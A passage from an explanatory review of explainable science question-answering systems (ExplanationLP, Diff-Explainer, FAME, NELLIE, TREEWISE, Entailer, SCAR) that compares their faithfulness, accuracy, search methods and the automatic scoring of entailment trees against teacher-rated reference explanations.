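| Σ yⱼ ≥ 2yᵢ for each grounding fact i | A grounding fact must connect two abstract facts, or an abstract fact and the hypothesis. |

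This is a linear program because the objective and constraints only add up multiples of the variables. The rule about links stops the solver from picking two redundant facts without counting the penalty between them. The system has only nine adjustable weights, which its designers tuned by trying many settings and keeping the one that gave the most correct answers.

ExplanationLP has system-level faithfulness because it picks the option with the largest Ω and does not also consider a direct score. Its scores are also more transparent than Entailer's. A reader with the graph and the nine weights could recompute most of Ω by counting words, since only the semantic similarity comes from a neural network.

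But the graph only tells the reader that these facts matched the answer best. Its links have no direction, and it doesn't show which facts combine or what follows from them. Matching words can even lead a system to support an answer with a fact that contradicts it. In *Diff-Explainer*, Thayaparan, Valentino and colleagues (2021) report how ExplanationLP handled a question about why people on Earth have only ever observed one half of the Moon. It chose "The Moon does not rotate on its axis", and one of its supporting facts was "the moon rotates on its axis".

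ExplanationLP relies heavily on word overlap. When Thayaparan and colleagues removed the cohesion score between the hypothesis and the abstract facts, its accuracy on WorldTree questions fell from 61.4% to 38.7%. In another example, the system correctly answered that a piece of ice on a warm sidewalk will melt. It selected the definition of melting, but also facts about ice wedging and weathering. Those facts don't support the answer, yet they were part of the winning selection, so an explanation that left them out would be tidier and less faithful to how the system chose its answer.

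### Making the solver trainable

The sentence-similarity network in ExplanationLP can't learn from the system's wrong answers. Neural networks learn by following small improvements, and a small change in the scores usually leaves the solver's all-or-nothing selection exactly as it was. Diff-Explainer gets around this by letting the solver select a node partially, with a value anywhere between 0 and 1. It solves

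maximize ⟨W, Y⟩ subject to Y − diag(Y)diag(Y)ᵀ ⪰ 0

together with versions of ExplanationLP's constraints. W holds the link scores, and the diagonal of the matrix Y gives the extent to which each node is selected. The condition on the right replaces the demand for zeros and ones and makes the problem convex, which means that the solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally the best. All the answer options sit in one graph, and their values must add up to 1. Training can then pass an error in the answer back through the solver to the network that compares sentences.

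The system answered 62.6% of WorldTree questions correctly with that network frozen and 71.5% with it trained. Fact selection improved less. The share of top-ranked facts that appeared in the reference explanations rose from 52.0% to 56.8%, and the share for the top two facts together rose from 40.4% to 41.9%.

Diff-Explainer still computes the answer and selects the facts in the same calculation, so it can claim system-level faithfulness, though less strongly. It shows the reader the two facts with the highest values, but facts with lower values may also have affected the answer. The link scores are also harder to interpret, because training adjusts the network to pick correct options, and the resulting scores may not measure how relevant a fact is.

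Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *A Differentiable Integer Linear Programming Solver for Explanation-Based Natural Language Inference*, returned to all-or-nothing selection with a successor, Diff-Comb Explainer. During training, Diff-Comb Explainer solves the integer linear program, shifts the scores in the direction that should reduce error, solves it again, and learns from the difference between the two selections. Accuracy rose to 73.5%, and the share of reference facts among the top two rose to 47.6%.

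The same paper introduces a measure it calls "faithfulness", which counts a question as a success if a right answer comes with at least one reference fact or a wrong answer comes with none. Diff-Comb Explainer scored 74.5%, ExplanationLP 71.1%, and BERT, a neural network that read retrieved facts alongside each option, 52.7%. This measures whether good answers and good facts occur together, but not whether the facts produced the answers. A program that fixed all its answers in advance, then printed a reference fact beside each right one and an irrelevant fact beside each wrong one, would score 100% even though the facts had no influence on its answers.

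### Planning the steps of a proof

A graph of selected facts leaves out the direction of inference, and FAME puts it back. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning*, designed it to build an entailment tree for each option from the bottom up, starting with facts and drawing conclusions until one supports the hypothesis. A language model with 770 million parameters, the *controller*, reads the hypothesis, the tree so far and up to 25 available sentences. It then proposes one of three actions:

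- *Retrieve*: fetch facts that resemble a chosen sentence.
- *Entail*: send chosen sentences to another network, which writes a conclusion from them.
- *End*: stop, and declare the hypothesis proved or unproved.

In one example, the hypothesis is that plants use chlorophyll to produce sugar in photosynthesis. FAME retrieves facts about photosynthesis and combines two of them: photosynthesis turns carbon dioxide, water and sunlight into carbohydrates, and carbohydrates are made of sugars. It concludes that photosynthesis produces sugar and uses this conclusion to retrieve more facts. One of these is that plants use chlorophyll to perform photosynthesis, which FAME combines with its earlier conclusion to derive the hypothesis.

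A separate classifier, the verifier, scores each step from 0 to 1. The score of a tree is

V = ½ (average step score + support for the hypothesis)

where the support depends on how similar the tree's final conclusion is to the hypothesis and on whether the verifier thinks the conclusion entails it.

The best-looking step may lead to a dead end, so FAME looks ahead using Monte-Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It has a budget of 30 trials for each option. In each trial it follows the most promising sequence of actions found so far, adds one new action, scores the resulting tree and uses that score to update its estimates for the earlier actions. At every point it picks the action with the highest value of

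Q + 0.2 · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the estimated quality of the trees the action leads to, P is the controller's initial score for the action, n is how often FAME has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all actions at that point. Whether FAME tries an untested action depends mostly on P, and Q matters more as trials accumulate. Hong and colleagues compared search methods with the same budget on their development questions. Accuracy was 59.1% when the search always took the controller's highest-scoring action, 64.2% with beam search, which keeps the three best partial trees at each stage, and 67.7% with Monte-Carlo search.

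FAME then scores each option as the average of V and the controller's likelihood for the action "End: proved". For a question about how long the Moon takes to go around Earth, "30 days" scored 0.96 and the other options scored between 0.23 and 0.29. In the tree for "7 days", the average step score was 0.0009, so the verifier had rejected the reasoning almost completely. But the tree's conclusion supported the hypothesis perfectly, and averaging the two scores gave a V of 0.50. Entailer's product or NELLIE's minimum would have put such a proof close to zero.

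The controller's share of the score also weakens FAME's claim to system-level faithfulness. The controller's input includes the question and the option as well as the tree, and it was trained to label wrong options unproved at every stage, even before any tree had been built. Its likelihood may therefore partly score the option directly. In an invented example, one option has a tree with a V of 0.90 and a controller likelihood of 0.30, while another has 0.60 and 0.95. The second option wins by 0.78 to 0.60, although its tree is worse.

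The network that writes FAME's conclusions also receives the hypothesis, which can bias those conclusions towards the desired result. Creswell and Shanahan's forward-reasoning system, Selection-Inference, is stricter. It withholds the question both from the network that draws conclusions and from the final step, which chooses the answer option that most closely matches the last conclusion. Creswell and Shanahan also trained each network separately and never tuned the whole system for accuracy. The network that selects the facts does receive the question, so it could still favour facts that support a likely answer.

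This strictness may reduce accuracy somewhat, although the two systems differ in many other ways. Hong and colleagues tested FAME on the EntailmentBank questions with the wrong options put back. Given exactly the facts in each question's reference tree, FAME scored 91.5% and Selection-Inference 83.2%. With irrelevant facts mixed in, the scores were 78.2% and 72.9%. When FAME had to find its own facts, it scored 67.1%, compared with 53.1% for a version of Entailer built on a language model of the same size.

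FAME's trees were better than Entailer's but far from reliable. Three students checked the trees for the chosen answers to 50 questions. All the facts in FAME's trees were true, 66% of the steps were valid, and 82% of the final conclusions supported the chosen answer. Only 46% of the trees met all three criteria, against 24% for Entailer.

A separate analysis of 50 wrong answers traced 40% of them to an invalid step. In one, FAME concluded that planting a tree has a negative impact from the premises that planting trees has a positive impact on an environment and that a negative impact is the opposite of a positive one. Another 32% began with a badly worded hypothesis, and in the remaining 28% the conclusion didn't support the answer option. Because the proof tree helped determine which option FAME chose, these faults plausibly caused the wrong answers as well as weakening the explanations.

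### Explaining an answer that is already known

EntailmentWriter, which Dalvi and colleagues built alongside EntailmentBank, has no answer to choose. Its input is a hypothesis made from a question and its correct answer, plus a numbered list of sentences. A version of T5 with 11 billion parameters then writes the whole tree in one pass as a line of text, such as:

`sent2 & sent5 -> int1: Eruptions block sunlight; sent4 & int1 -> hypot`

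Sentences 2 and 5 together entail a new conclusion, that eruptions block sunlight. That conclusion and sentence 4 together entail the hypothesis. The network refers to the supplied sentences by number, so it can't invent a leaf of the proof tree.

The answer is part of EntailmentWriter's input, so the tree can't affect it, even when the tree's conclusion contradicts it. In one example, the question is whether a person can see someone in a dark room, and the correct answer is no. EntailmentWriter selected the right leaves but concluded from them that the person outside can see the person in the dark room. A system that relied on the tree might have changed its answer.

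For comparison, Creswell and Shanahan built a system in which the network writes an answer after the tree. This design doesn't solve the problem, because the network still receives the question as input and can answer without using the tree.

Valentino, Thayaparan and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid Autoregressive Inference for Scalable Multi-hop Explanation Regeneration*, worked on a related task in which a program receives a correct hypothesis and ranks the facts in WorldTree by how likely they are to belong to its explanation. Their system, SCAR, scores each fact as

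0.89 · relevance + 0.11 · explanatory power

Relevance combines shared words with a neural network's estimate of similar meaning. Explanatory power measures how often annotators used a fact to explain similar hypotheses, which favors broad principles such as those about friction or gravity. SCAR adds the best fact to the text of the hypothesis and searches again, so it can find facts that have little in common with the question but are linked to it through another fact. It scored 56.2 on a measure that rewards ranking reference facts near the top, against 57.1 for the best slower system, and took 0.19 seconds per question instead of 9.6.

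SCAR's ranking doesn't explain why a system chose an answer, because the system chose it before SCAR ranked the facts. But Valentino and colleagues also ran SCAR on every option of a question and chose the option whose facts had the highest total score. This method answered 61.1% of the development questions correctly without further training. SCAR has system-level faithfulness when used this way, for the same reason as ExplanationLP. So whether an explanation is post-hoc depends on how people use a system as well as how they built it.

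Explaining known answers was still worth studying. Dalvi and colleagues wanted to separate whether a derivation is correct from whether it is useful to the reader, and starting from a correct answer also removes errors caused by choosing a wrong one. If the hypothesis is true and the program has all the facts it needs, a bad tree must be due to bad reasoning. Adding irrelevant sentences then tests whether the program can pick out the right facts, and giving it the whole collection tests whether it can find them. The work also helped systems that choose answers, since FAME's controller first learned by imitating EntailmentBank's trees.

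The task is limited because it uses only correct answers. A program that could write an equally persuasive tree for any option would do well on it, but its trees would not help readers decide which answer to believe.

The table compares the designs as their authors normally use them. The last column records whether the explanation shows which statements follow from which.

| Design | Does the answer depend on the explanation? | Are the leaves grounded? | Is the direction of inference shown? |
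|---|---|---|---|
| Entailer | Yes, in the basic version | No | Yes |
| NELLIE | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ExplanationLP | Yes | Yes | No |
| Diff-Explainer | Yes, but possibly also on facts not shown | Yes | No |
| FAME | Partly; the controller's likelihood also counts | Yes | Yes |
| Selection-Inference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EntailmentWriter | No | Yes | Yes |
| SCAR | No, unless it scores every option | Yes | No |

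## Accuracy comparisons: what proofs gain and cost

A system that must choose the option with the best proof might miss questions that its network would have answered correctly without one. The fairest test is to have the same network answer the same questions with and without proofs, as the Entailer paper does. The main results for NELLIE and its successor, TREEWISE, compare proof systems only with other explanation systems, which makes their scores harder to interpret.

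### One network, two ways of answering

Tafjord and colleagues based the direct answers on the score that Entailer's network gives each hypothesis without a proof. They produced the proof-based answers by running the full search with the same network. The network's earlier training included science exam questions from EntailmentBank, but they did not train it further on questions from either test.

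| Test | Questions | Direct answer | Best proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| QuaRTz | 557 | 74.1% | 75.4% |

The difference on QuaRTz is about seven questions, which is not statistically significant. These scores come from the most thorough search. Trying six sets of premises for the top hypothesis always did slightly better than using only the first. Allowing deeper proofs gave readers more to inspect but did not significantly change accuracy, even though 338 of Entailer's 500 OpenBookQA proofs had more than one level.

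Equal totals might suggest that the proof only restates the network's direct opinion at greater length. But Tafjord and colleagues found 51 OpenBookQA questions that the direct method got right and the proofs got wrong. If that count comes from the best configuration, the equal totals mean that there were also 51 questions on which only the proofs were right:

| | Proof right | Proof wrong |
|---|---|---|
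| **Direct answer right** | 325 | 51 |
| **Direct answer wrong** | 51 | 73 |

Only one of the two methods was right on about one question in five. Some of this is luck, because Entailer samples its premises at random and a second run would change some answers. Still, choosing the correct method whenever they differed would have scored 85.4%. Entailer's combined version made no significant gain, which suggests that the network's confidence is a poor guide to which answer is right.

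Each method correctly answered 51 questions that the other missed, so the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about four percentage points. Tafjord and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy from using proofs, but the test could have missed a small loss or gain.

The 325 questions that both methods got right are the hardest to interpret. The network may have judged the proofs on their premises or simply recognized the answers. Accuracy figures cannot distinguish these cases because the answer counts as correct in both.

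### Grounded proofs compared with ungrounded ones

NELLIE has a harder task than Entailer because outside facts must support the leaves of its proofs. Weir, Clark and Van Durme tested it on about 340 EntailmentBank questions, with the wrong answer options restored, and on the WorldTree questions. They also rebuilt Entailer in two sizes for comparison. The scores for Diff-Explainer and ExplanationLP come from those systems' own papers.

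| System | Parameters | Maximum depth | EntailmentBank | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELLIE | 3 billion | 5 | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Entailer | 3 billion | 3 | 48.7% | 45.2% |
| Entailer | 3 billion | 1 | 64.9% | 47.7% |
| Entailer | 11 billion | 3 | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Entailer | 11 billion | 1 | 71.1% | 74.1% |
| Diff-Explainer | – | – | – | 71.5% |
| ExplanationLP | – | – | – | 62.6% |

NELLIE came within two points of the larger Entailer at depth three, a gap of about six questions on EntailmentBank. On the same dataset, it led the smaller Entailer by almost 23 points at depth three, but by only 6.5 at depth one.

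Even the smaller lead doesn't show that grounding improves accuracy. NELLIE could consult WorldTree, a collection of facts that annotators wrote to explain questions like these, while Entailer had to rely on what its network had learned. NELLIE also had additional training data and considered far more candidate decompositions. Its parameter count excludes the 11-billion-parameter network that rewrites the answer options as hypotheses.

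NELLIE and Diff-Explainer scored almost the same on WorldTree, but NELLIE's explanations were more informative because Diff-Explainer selects supporting facts without showing what follows from them.

Building proofs also does not seem to eliminate the gap in accuracy between easier and harder questions. On EntailmentBank, NELLIE scored 76.4% on the easier questions and 60.4% on those from ARC's Challenge Set. The larger Entailer, at depth three, scored 77.3% and 64.2%.

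Much of NELLIE's accuracy depends on its neural parts. Accuracy dropped by three to four points when Weir, Clark and Van Durme stopped it from building decompositions around retrieved facts, and by one to one and a half points when they removed the templates. Using a smaller network to propose premises lowered accuracy by more than five points, even though that network could produce many more proposals in the same time. Weaker versions of the classifier that judges two-premise steps lowered it by three to seven points.

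### How a deeper search can lower accuracy

The smaller Entailer lost 16 points on EntailmentBank when it could build three levels of proof instead of one. The cause is probably Entailer's rule of keeping a sub-proof only if it raises a statement's score. If the first step of each proof stays the same, searching deeper can raise an option's score but never lower it, so accuracy can fall only if wrong options gain more than right ones.

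Searching deeper for proofs can often raise the score of a wrong option more than that of a right one. The premises for a right answer tend to be familiar truths that already score close to 1, whereas a proof of a wrong answer usually contains at least one doubtful premise. If the network searches deeper, it may find a bad argument for that premise.

An example with invented scores illustrates how the false acceptances that Weir, Sanders and colleagues warn about can change an answer. Suppose that the armor proof scores 0.90, as in the earlier example, and that Entailer is also trying to prove that a wooden table conducts electricity. Its premises are that the table is made of wood (0.99) and that wood conducts electricity (0.55), and the step scores 0.98. This proof scores 0.53, so Entailer chooses the armor. Going one level deeper, Entailer then supports the doubtful premise with two more,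 that wood contains water (0.98) and that water conducts electricity (0.98), and the classifier wrongly gives this step 0.98. The doubtful premise rises to 0.94 and the table's proof to 0.91, so Entailer chooses the table instead.

A larger network should make fewer such mistakes, and the results fit this. Going from one level to three raised the larger Entailer's accuracy by only 2.1 points on EntailmentBank and lowered it by 0.9 points on WorldTree.

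The size of the smaller network's loss is less certain. It lost only 2.5 points on WorldTree. At depth one, it scored 17 points higher on EntailmentBank than on WorldTree, whereas the scores of the larger Entailer and NELLIE each differed by at most three points between the two sets. The smaller network's 64.9% on EntailmentBank may therefore be unusually high, in which case the true loss from depth is smaller than 16 points.

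### Better judges of each step

If bad steps cause wrong answers, a stricter classifier should raise accuracy. Weir, Sanders and colleagues tested this with TREEWISE, which follows NELLIE's general method but uses ChatGPT to propose decompositions. They compared two versions that differed only in how steps were judged. One used NELLIE's old classifier and a prompted ChatGPT. The other used replacements that the team had trained on thousands of GPT-4 judgments, in which GPT-4 scored decompositions by the team's detailed rules.

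They also tested two simpler methods in which ChatGPT wrote trees without a systematic search, either all at once or one step at a time. Each produced five trees per answer option and chose the option with the highest-scoring tree. They tested all the methods on 340 EntailmentBank questions, first with WorldTree as the source of facts and then with Wikipedia.

| Method | With WorldTree | With Wikipedia |
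|---|---|---|
| TREEWISE, new step judges | 79.2% | 73.2% |
| TREEWISE, old step judges | 72.8% | 69.0% |
| Whole tree at once, new scorer | 68.7% | 57.6% |
| One step at a time, new scorer | 66.4% | 56.8% |

With the new judges, TREEWISE answered about 22 more questions correctly using WorldTree and 14 more using Wikipedia. Search also helped, as TREEWISE beat the better of the simpler methods by 10.5 points with WorldTree and by 15.6 with Wikipedia, where the facts are within longer passages. The new judges also raised TREEWISE's accuracy from 46.1% to 51.3% on 419 questions from HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia.

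TREEWISE may choose more right answers because its classifier recognizes false hypotheses, even if it is no better at judging whether conclusions follow from premises. The rules for science questions penalize false premises as well as bad inferences, and experts who applied them to decompositions of wrong ARC answers rated none as sufficient. A classifier trained to this standard could therefore succeed by rejecting every decomposition of a hypothesis it recognizes as false. The training judgments came from GPT-4, a stronger model than the one proposing the decompositions, so some of GPT-4's knowledge of science may also have reached TREEWISE through them.

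The table also leaves out ChatGPT's accuracy when it answers the questions directly. TREEWISE's 79.2% is higher than the accuracy of other ways of choosing answers with ChatGPT's trees, but we can't tell from the table whether ChatGPT would have done better without the trees.

### Time and unanswered questions

Entailer needed about 80 seconds for a four-option question when it built one level of proof, and about 360 seconds when it built up to three. At those rates, the 500 OpenBookQA questions take 11 hours with one level and 50 hours with three, without a significant gain in accuracy. NELLIE has a limit of three minutes per option, or 12 minutes for a four-option question.

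TREEWISE limits its search by the number of statements it expands rather than by time. It can expand 80 statements per hypothesis and generates about 40 decompositions of each statement, so a full search could involve more than 3,000 candidate decompositions for one answer option. Weir, Sanders and colleagues considered GPT-4 too slow and expensive to judge steps on this scale, so they trained smaller models to imitate it.

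The search for grounded proofs also leaves some questions unanswered, and these count as wrong, whereas random guessing would get about a quarter of them right. If NELLIE found no proof for 12 questions out of 100, guessing on those would add about three points to its score, which is more than its gap to the larger Entailer at depth three. A student checking homework may find "no proof found" more useful than a confident guess, but it scores the same as a wrong answer.

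### Plain language models have moved ahead

In 2022, much larger language models already answered these questions more accurately than Entailer. Tafjord and colleagues cite OpenBookQA scores of 91.0% for Google's PaLM (540 billion parameters) and 88.4% for GPT-3 (175 billion). This doesn't show that proofs lowered Entailer's accuracy, because PaLM was about 49 times as large and its prompt included worked examples with written reasoning, while Entailer received no examples from the test. GPT-3 had earlier scored 65.4% without such reasoning, so scores can depend heavily on how researchers use a model.

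By 2026, small models had reached a similar level on ARC. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested several open models on 500 Challenge Set questions. Gemma-4-E4B, which needs about 15 gigabytes of graphics memory, answered 90.6% correctly at about 0.19 seconds per question. When prompted to reason step by step first, it scored 87.8% and took 0.65 seconds. The margins of error overlap, so this isn't good evidence that reasoning lowered accuracy, but it clearly didn't help much.

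Such figures need care because other scores in the same evaluation may not reflect the models' ability. Phi-4-Reasoning got about 27% of the questions right, barely better than guessing, and Qwen3-8B scored between 31% and 51% depending on the prompt. Both models are built for reasoning, so the low scores more plausibly come from answers that were cut off by the length limit, or that the scoring program couldn't read, than from a lack of school science knowledge.

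Plain models now also do very well on much harder science questions. GPQA Diamond contains 198 graduate-level questions that experts could answer but most skilled non-experts could not, even with web access. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first on September 1, 2026, with 95.45%, in *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a ranking by the model-testing company Vals AI. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

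Before that point, the test could still show a benefit from longer reasoning. Vals AI tested several models with an extended "thinking" mode on and off:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.55% | 85.86% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.26% | 80.30% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 62.12% | 85.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025 preview) | 81.57% | 76.52% |

The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning with thinking on or off, so the comparison is between shorter and longer reasoning. Most of the models did better with thinking on, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse. Thinking could also take much longer. Claude Opus 4.5 took about 14 seconds per question with it off and 139 with it on. Entailer's six minutes no longer look extreme by comparison, although its questions were school science.

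This longer reasoning can improve accuracy when the questions are hard enough that the model gets many of them wrong. It is not a proof in Entailer's sense, because no separate procedure scores the steps and chooses the answer from them.

### Why a saturated test can hide a benefit

Researchers call a test *saturated* when it can no longer separate the best systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose a way to measure this. They take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ − s₅, and divide it by an estimate of the uncertainty in that gap:

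R = (s₁ − s₅) / uncertainty

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five scores are almost indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are far apart. In the Vals AI ranking, the first and fifth models differ by about 1.5 points, or three questions out of 198. This gives an index of about 0.97, and Akhtar and colleagues class 0.9 or above as very high. Of the 60 tests they studied, 29 scored at least 0.7. Larger tests tended to be less saturated, but keeping the test questions private made no clear difference.

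Suppose a plain model answers 95% of 340 EntailmentBank questions correctly, leaving 17 wrong answers. If a proof system built on the same model corrected six of them and introduced two new errors, accuracy would rise by about one point. Researchers couldn't distinguish that gain from chance, even though the proofs had corrected about a third of the model's mistakes.

A tie on such a test is therefore weak evidence that proofs don't help. Entailer's tie is stronger evidence, because its network got 124 OpenBookQA questions wrong and so had plenty of room to improve. But that network dates from 2022. Proofs might help a stronger model more, because it would evaluate the steps more accurately, or less, because it would already answer most questions correctly without them.

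### Recent hybrids on other kinds of questions

Two recent hybrids have been compared with a language model alone, but on other kinds of questions. *A Novel Architecture for Symbolic Reasoning with Decision Trees and LLM Agents* (2025) used ProofWriter, a set of logic problems that state all the necessary facts and rules in simple English. The language model alone scored 78.3%, and adding a symbolic check of its reasoning raised this to 82.6%. A full hybrid, in which symbolic and neural parts worked together throughout, reached 85.5%.

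These gains may not carry over to school science. In ProofWriter, the main difficulty is applying the stated rules correctly, which symbolic programs do well. Science questions leave most of the necessary facts unstated, and an error in one of those facts can lead a proof to the wrong answer even if every step is valid.

*NeSy-RAG* (2026) tested a hybrid on questions that sometimes can't be answered without more information from the user. The hybrid scored 61.1%, while two language models working from retrieved text scored 42.8% and 53.7%. It took 7.4 seconds per question, compared with 11.4 and 25.1 for the language models. In a second setup, which the paper treats as an upper limit for language models without extra training, the same two models scored 64.1% and 69.9%.

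The hybrid correctly identified 61% of the cases where information was missing. The language models identified only 19% with retrieved text and 23% in the second setup, because they tended to give a definite answer anyway. Ranking by overall accuracy would hide this advantage, since the hybrid scored below the stronger language-model setup.

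## Automatic scoring against reference explanations

A system's accuracy doesn't measure how good its explanations are. The easiest way to measure that is to have a program compare each explanation with one a person wrote for the same question, which researchers call the *gold* explanation. This is quick and repeatable, but a good explanation can score poorly just because the annotator explained the answer differently.

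### How EntailmentBank scores a tree

Dalvi and colleagues set three tasks, each of which asks a program to build an entailment tree for a correct answer. The tasks differ in the sentences the program can use:

- Task 1 supplies only the leaves of the gold tree.
- Task 2 mixes those leaves with irrelevant sentences, called distractors, to make 30 in total.
- Task 3 supplies the full collection of facts, which comes mainly from WorldTree.

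The scoring program first works out which conclusions in the system's tree correspond to which conclusions in the gold tree. It ignores the wording and compares the leaves that each conclusion rests on. If A and B are the two sets of leaves, their similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity J of two sets of leaves is the number of leaves they share divided by the number of different leaves across both sets. In the armor tree, "a suit of armor is made of metal" rests on two leaves. If a gold conclusion rests on those two and one more, J is 2/3. The program pairs each of the system's conclusions with the gold conclusion that gives the highest J, or with a blank if no gold conclusion shares a leaf with it.

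The program then scores the tree in three ways:

- *Leaves*: whether the tree uses the same facts as the gold tree.
- *Steps*: whether each step has exactly the same inputs as a gold step.
- *Intermediates*: whether each intermediate conclusion means roughly the same as its gold partner. A neural network called BLEURT rates the similarity of the two sentences, and a rating above 0.28 counts as a match.

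Each score is an F1, which combines precision P, the share of the system's items that match the gold tree, with recall R, the share of the gold tree's items that the system found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a gold tree has four leaves and a system picks five, three of which are in the gold tree, the system has a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.67. The whole tree counts as correct only if all three F1 scores are 1.0.

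On 300 sentence pairs that people had scored, BLEURT accepted 88% of the good matches but also 20% of the bad ones. If its errors were independent, a tree with three good intermediate conclusions would have about a one-in-three chance of having at least one wrongly rejected.

EntailmentWriter, which writes a whole tree in one pass, set the baseline in 2021:

| Task | Leaves F1 | Steps F1 | Intermediates F1 | Whole tree correct |
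|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: right facts only | 99.0% | 51.5% | 71.2% | 35.3% |
| 2: with distractors | 89.1% | 41.4% | 66.2% | 25.6% |
| 3: full collection | 39.9% | 7.4% | 35.9% | 2.9% |

Distractors lowered scores only modestly, since EntailmentWriter still found most of the right leaves. The full collection was much harder, partly because the 25 sentences retrieved for EntailmentWriter contained only 66.1% of the necessary facts on average.

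With distractors, 69 of the 87 trees that EntailmentWriter matched perfectly had only one step. It matched the gold tree on 79.3% of the questions whose gold tree had one step, 17.9% of those with two, and none of the 79 with five or more. The headline score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles longer chains of reasoning.

### Valid trees that score zero

Suppose the gold tree for the armor question combines in one step the facts that a suit of armor is made of steel, steel is a metal, and metal conducts electricity. A system uses the same facts but first concludes that a suit of armor is made of metal, then combines that conclusion with the third fact. Both trees are valid, and the second is arguably clearer.

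| | Inputs to each step |
|---|---|
| Gold tree | Fact 1, fact 2 and fact 3 |
| System's tree | Fact 1 and fact 2; then the new conclusion and fact 3 |

The leaves all match and score 100%. Neither of the system's steps has the same inputs as the gold step, so the steps score 0% and the whole tree counts as wrong. Dalvi and colleagues report that this pattern was the most common reason their program rejected valid trees.

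They knew that treating the gold tree as the only valid one was an approximation, but considered it reasonable for the first two tasks, where a program has few sentences to work with. For the third, they removed sentences similar to the gold leaves from the collection to make it harder for a program to build an alternative tree.

To estimate the effect, they judged 50 Task 1 trees themselves and found 58% correct, compared with about 36% under automatic scoring. With 50 trees, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the automatic score is clearly too low.

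This affects some designs more than others. *METGEN* (2022) combines exactly two premises at every step, but 26% of the test questions have a gold tree with a step that combines more than two. METGEN scores zero on those questions, however good its trees are. Its overall score was still higher than EntailmentWriter's on all three tasks.

### What later systems gained

*SEER* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reported overall scores 1.7, 1.4 and 1.0 points above the strongest earlier system on the three EntailmentBank tasks. Wizwand, which collects published results, lists SEER at 40.6% without distractors (*Entailment Tree Generation on EntailmentBank Task 1 (No Distractors)*) and 34.7% with them. On the full collection, SEER scored 6.0 points above a system called RLET, which Wizwand lists at 6.9%, so SEER must have scored about 12.9%.

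| System | Right facts only | With distractors | Full collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter, T5-11B | 35.3% | 25.6% | 2.9% |
| EntailmentWriter, T5-large | 33.5% | 20.9% | 2.4% |
| SEER, T5-large | 40.6% | 34.7% | about 12.9% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because both systems use a T5 model of the same size. SEER made its largest gain with distractors, but by this measure it still failed on about seven out of eight trees when it had to find its own facts.

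The strongest earlier system on the task with distractors was NLProofS, from *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (2022). SEER beat it by about five trees out of 340. NLProofS chose better leaves, with an F1 of 90.3% against 86.4%, while SEER matched more steps, with 56.8% against 47.2%. Because the scoring may be rejecting dozens of valid trees, a lead of five is weak evidence that SEER is better.

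SEER's training also makes its gains harder to interpret. The system learns by building trees and receiving a reward for each step: 1 if the step perfectly matches a gold step, −0.5 if the finished tree doesn't use it, and −1 otherwise. In the armor example, both valid steps would earn −1, the same as a nonsensical step. Part of SEER's improvement could therefore come from learning how finely the annotators divided their proofs, which would raise its score without making its reasoning more valid.

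### What science teachers found missing

Jansen and colleagues studied the undercounting on a larger scale, using explanations that are sets of facts without a tree structure. One of their questions is what will most likely happen when people clear trees from land, and the answer is soil erosion. The gold explanation contains the facts that trees are plants, that roots are part of a plant, that plant roots inhibit soil erosion, and that removing an inhibitor lets a process happen. A neural network produced the facts that tree roots decrease soil erosion and that soil erosion increases as deforestation increases, along with some definitions. This explanation is good, but it scores zero because it shares no facts with the gold one.

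Rating every WorldTree fact for every question would have taken about 40 million ratings. Jansen and colleagues therefore had two networks pick the 20 most promising facts for each question and added any gold facts that both had missed. This gave an average of 28.9 facts per question and about 126,000 to rate in total. Three science teachers, each with 8 to 20 years of experience, did the rating, and two of them usually rated each fact. These are some of the ratings for a question about why burning fossil fuels contributes to acid rain:

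| Rating | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Core | Emitting sulfur dioxide causes acid rain. |
| 2 | Important | Burning fossil fuels causes pollution. |
| 1 | Extra detail | Coal is a kind of fossil fuel. |
| 0 | Irrelevant | The air contains carbon dioxide. |

The teachers considered 98.5% of the gold facts relevant. But they also found 80,600 relevant facts missing from the gold explanations, or about 18 per question, whereas a gold explanation has only about six facts. They rated 43,600 of the missing facts as core or important.

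Two teachers gave the same fact the same rating 61% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The teachers' kappa was 0.46, which is moderate agreement by a common rule of thumb and implies that they would have agreed about 28% of the time by chance. In 88% of the disagreements, the ratings were only one point apart. The teachers said that some of them preferred minimal explanations while others wanted more detail. If experienced teachers differ on what an explanation needs, one annotator's choice is a poor standard for marking other choices wrong.

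### How hand-checking changes the ranking

Jansen and colleagues then compared automatic scores with human judgement for three systems. The first used a version of T5 to write out the facts. The second, TFR-BERT, ranked the facts and kept the top eight. The third filled in ready-made patterns, called schemas, with matching facts. All three gave about eight facts per question, so none had an advantage from longer explanations.

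*Relevance* is the share of an explanation's facts that bear on the question. *Completeness*, in its yes-or-no form, is whether the facts together lead from question to answer without a significant gap. Automatic scoring approximates this by checking whether the explanation contains every gold fact that the teachers rated core or important. One of the paper's authors judged completeness directly for 50 questions, and a science teacher's judgements agreed with the author's 89% of the time.

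| System | Relevance, automatic | Relevance, by hand | Completeness, automatic | Completeness, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| TFR-BERT | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Schemas | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

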